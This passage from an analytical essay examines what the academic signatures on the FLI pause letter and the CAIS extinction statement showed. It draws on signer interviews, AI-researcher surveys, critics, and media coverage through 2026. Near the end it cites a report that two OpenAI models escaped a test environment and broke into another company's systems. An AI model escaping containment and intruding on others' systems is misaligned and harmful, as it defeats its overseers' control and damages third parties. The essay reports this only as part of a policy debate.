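The Elon statement still has ten heads among fewer than 200 signatories, while the two AI risk lists have none among roughly 2,000 entries. The Elon statement was easier for heads to sign because it was about higher education, their own business. Some universities have signatories on both the Elon list and the AI risk lists. Otago's chancellor signed the Elon statement, and a department head and a centre co-director at Otago signed the FLI letter. At Elon, Anderson signed both the FLI letter and the CAIS statement, but the university's president is on neither copy.

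## What the academic signatures were taken to show

People drew three conclusions from the professors' names on the two lists. Some took a signature as agreement with the text. Others took the hundreds of professors' signatures as evidence that experts in general were worried. The most modest conclusion was that the subject deserved attention because serious people had signed. The evidence supports this last conclusion fairly well and the one about expert opinion least.

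### Did the signers agree with the text?

The best evidence about the FLI letter is the MIT course paper by Struckman and Kupiec. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signer from MIT, hoping that their MIT addresses would get the emails past the spam filter. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered two questionnaires to anyone too busy to talk. About a quarter of the 143 people they approached contributed.

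Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. But they shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast. They wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful, push regulators to act, or get the public to take notice.

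Some of the contributors ran parts of a university. Benjamin Rosman, who leads a robotics and AI laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document. "You weigh it up," he told them, and on average the letter's sentiment matched his own. Alessandro Saffiotti, head of a robotics laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, hoped to alert politicians and the public to the uncontrolled use of language models. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, director of research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. (None of the three is among the 33 leaders counted from the early FLI list.)

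Baeza-Yates signed anyway because the main signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact. His reason shows that signatures are not always separate judgements. If a professor signs partly because Yoshua Bengio has signed, the two names are weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed both texts, although he "disagreed with almost every line" of the FLI letter. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He himself worried about job losses, polarisation and better phishing emails. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told students in late April, though he would not say whether it was coming. CAIS published its sentence about extinction a month later. The sentence gives no date, so Vardi could sign it without changing his mind.

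The sample over-represents people at MIT and people with public email addresses, and it leaves out everyone who ignored the message. Most of the replies also date from late April and early May, when no lab had paused, and some signers may have remembered being more sceptical in March than they really were. But a few clear cases are enough to show that signing the FLI letter did not require agreeing with it. Nobody seems to have interviewed the CAIS signers in the same way. Their statement was a single sentence, which gave them far less to disagree with, but Bruce Schneier still regretted signing it.

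### Did experts in general agree?

FLI and CAIS chose whom to invite, and neither published how many of those people declined or never answered. A list of 200 professors, for example, would be impressive if the organisers had asked 300, but if they had asked 5,000, the same list would suggest that most professors were unconvinced or uninterested.

Surveys at least start from a defined group. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that first ran its survey in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human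 extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority.

Researchers also decline surveys, but we can estimate how many. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* put the number of invitations at about 20,000, which implies that roughly one researcher in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society of AI researchers, was among those who declined. He thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the series, defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and attributed some of the criticism to her team's terse account of the 2022 round. Her team has also tested whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond. Nobody can do this for the FLI or CAIS list without knowing who was invited to sign.

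*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, gives a very different impression. It invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, more than three quarters of them from people in universities or research organisations. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

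O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and hide this variety. That seems right, but the 3.4% doesn't show that the other 96.6% would have refused to sign the CAIS statement. A researcher can put misuse first and still want reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. The share also depends on which answers are counted, and adding those about alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment would raise it to about 10% at most. The response rate was poor, with 7.6% of those invited starting the survey and only about 4% included in the final data.

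Field (2025) reported a smaller survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The people least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least worried. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but people who aren't worried may also have little reason to read about the subject.

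According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters polled in July 2023 agreed with the CAIS sentence, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates polled in 2024. Polling a random sample of professors on the same sentence would be the obvious way to find out how typical the CAIS signers were.

Together, the surveys suggest that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe but few make it their main worry. The CAIS signers are therefore not a fringe, though the surveys don't justify saying that "experts" as a group put extinction first. The evidence is also old for a fast-moving field, because even the survey published in March 2026 used answers from summer 2024. And since the surveys covered researchers, they are weak evidence of what deans and department heads in other subjects think.

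### Absentees and objectors

The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. DW pointed out on the day of the CAIS release that he was the only one of the three who had not signed. He had a substantive reason not to, since Field cites him as believing that the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. CAIS's press release covered his absence only indirectly, by noting that leaders from Meta, where he worked, had not signed. This made his absence look like one company's decision, when it also reflected a disagreement among the field's most honoured scientists.

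Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, opposed both texts. He called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". After the CAIS release he wrote a newsletter column, *Existential Risk?*, in which he said he respected some of the scientists who had signed but did not understand their fear. Most other academics who did not sign gave no explanation. They may have disagreed, been too busy, or never heard from the organisers, so their silence is not evidence of support or opposition.

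The FLI letter cited 12 pieces of research to support its warning about AI with human-competitive intelligence. Four researchers whose work it cited, none of whom had signed it, criticised the letter: Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had co-written one of the cited papers, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Dori-Hacohen said that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

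Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is fair as a general rule, since scholars often cite people they disagree with, but it doesn't settle the complaint, because Bender disputed even the sentence that the paper was cited to support. She had written on Twitter that the harms described in the paper "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'"

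Some of the signers' colleagues also objected. Bengio and Valérie Pisano, who ran Mila, signed both texts. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar, two of the institute's core members, argued against the focus on extinction, so the directors' signatures did not represent the views of everyone there.

### Whose names drew the attention?

News reports mostly gave company chiefs more prominence than professors. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, named four more company founders before Bengio, who "signed too". Two months later, Roose began his New York Times report on the CAIS statement by citing "industry leaders". Time led with the chief executives of the top AI companies, "along with hundreds of other AI scientists and experts". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology*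 (2023) named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI as the notable signatories and mentioned Hinton further down.

Some headlines described the signers more narrowly than the articles did. DW put "executives" in its headline but named Hinton and Bengio first in the text. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* includes professors and "institutional chairs" among the signers, which is about as close as the coverage came to mentioning academic leaders.

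This order made sense for editors, because professors often warn about technology and it is bigger news when a chief executive warns about his own product. The executives probably drew most of the attention, and the academics made the statement harder to dismiss as a business manoeuvre.

The Center for AI Safety gave academics more prominence in its press release, but it ranked them by prizes, textbooks and citations. It listed three Turing Award winners, scholars who wrote standard textbooks, the two most cited computer scientists, and Dawn Song as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. It presented Bengio and Stuart Russell as textbook authors, without naming their research centres, and mentioned no university offices.

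These credentials are good evidence that the signers understand computing, and a decent reason to listen to them. They are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because citations measure how much other researchers have used someone's work, not how well that person forecasts. The third Turing winner, Martin Hellman, won for cryptography rather than AI.

### The charge of marketing

Critics soon suggested that the warnings were good for business. The Los Angeles Times quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. The writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the publicity was linked to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had asked for rules and then took part in the discussions when lawmakers wrote them.

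The academic signatures are the best evidence against this charge. Most professors of philosophy or medicine have no AI product to sell, and Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely. But even a sincere professor can help a company by making its product sound immensely powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suspected that the FLI letter would do this.

The argument was still going in September 2026, three years after the CAIS statement, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his post as either a gaffe or fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. As evidence that the fear wasn't invented to sell shares, Axios answered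 that influential figures had held this position for years. Its first example was an academic, Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%.

### Lazar, Howard and Narayanan

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan criticized the CAIS statement on the day of its release, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accept that AI might increase the risk of extinction, but deny that reducing this risk is a global priority, because they think a global priority should be urgent as well as important.

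They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments, and the researchers should call for such systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. If the danger is further off and depends on an unpredictable scientific advance, as they thought most signers believed, then harms that AI already causes should come first. They added that people would misuse AI dangerously long before an AI went rogue. They also worried about the executives on what they called an "AI power list", whose proposals for regulation would strengthen their own companies.

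The dilemma leaves out the intermediate position of someone who is unsure when dangerous systems will arrive but thinks the precautions will take years to prepare, and so has a reason to start early. CAIS also never asked anyone to neglect present harms, and its press release called it "crucial" to address them. The assumption that the danger was far away also looks weaker now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by July 2026, staff at the leading companies were warning about AI that designs its own successors, and two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

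The argument about power has held up better, because it doesn't depend on when dangerous AI arrives and the companies have become much more powerful since 2023. But it applies less well to the academic signers. A head of clinical haematology in Cape Town signed the same statement as Altman but has nothing to gain from licensing rules for AI labs.

Seth Lazar signed the FLI letter, which is consistent with his criticism of the CAIS statement. The FLI letter objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", called for liability and auditing, and did not make extinction its only concern. Treating both texts as the work of one "doomer" camp would wrongly count him as a supporter of the CAIS statement.

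### The statements of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) again pointed to signatories' prizes and citations, this time for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The preamble repeats CAIS's earlier aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many "experts and public figures" are concerned. An undated copy of the page shows 71,390 signatures.

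This time FLI mixed the scholars with a much wider range of signatories. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), introduces Bengio as the world's most cited AI scientist and lists Nobel laureates alongside clergy, actors and a retired admiral. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives the two men equal prominence in its headline. The mixture shows breadth of support, but it makes the list even less useful as a measure of what academics think.

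Tegmark nevertheless said in the release that "experts want to ban it", though the signatures show only that some experts do. The Center for AI Safety went nearly as far, writing in its newsletter that the range of signers showed that opinions were changing. It also reported an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, among others, that the statement gave no details of how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, which is a defence of signatures as a call for attention.

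In July 2026 two statements appeared about two weeks apart. "We Must Act Now", on the economic effects of AI, had more than 200 signers, whom the law firm CMS (2026) described as economists, AI researchers, technology executives and Nobel laureates. "Pacing the Frontier" relied on a different sort of authority, that of employees at the companies building the most advanced AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

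A copy of the list saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter are anonymous. An anonymous engineer still adds to the number of worried insiders, but the CAIS list relied on each signer's reputation, so a professor signing it anonymously would have added almost nothing. Dawn Song, whom CAIS had presented in 2023 as a much-cited scholar, is listed here as a vice-president at Meta. Ball, now at OpenAI, also signed.

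Insiders know things that professors don't, such as what unreleased models can do and how much of their companies' research AI already does. US congressman Josh Gottheimer relied on this when he backed the statement, citing "serious warnings from the people building them" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). But insiders are easier to accuse of marketing, since they own shares and their employers gain from looking powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so signing it probably took less courage than defying an employer would have. Professors are freer to say that nobody should build the newest systems.
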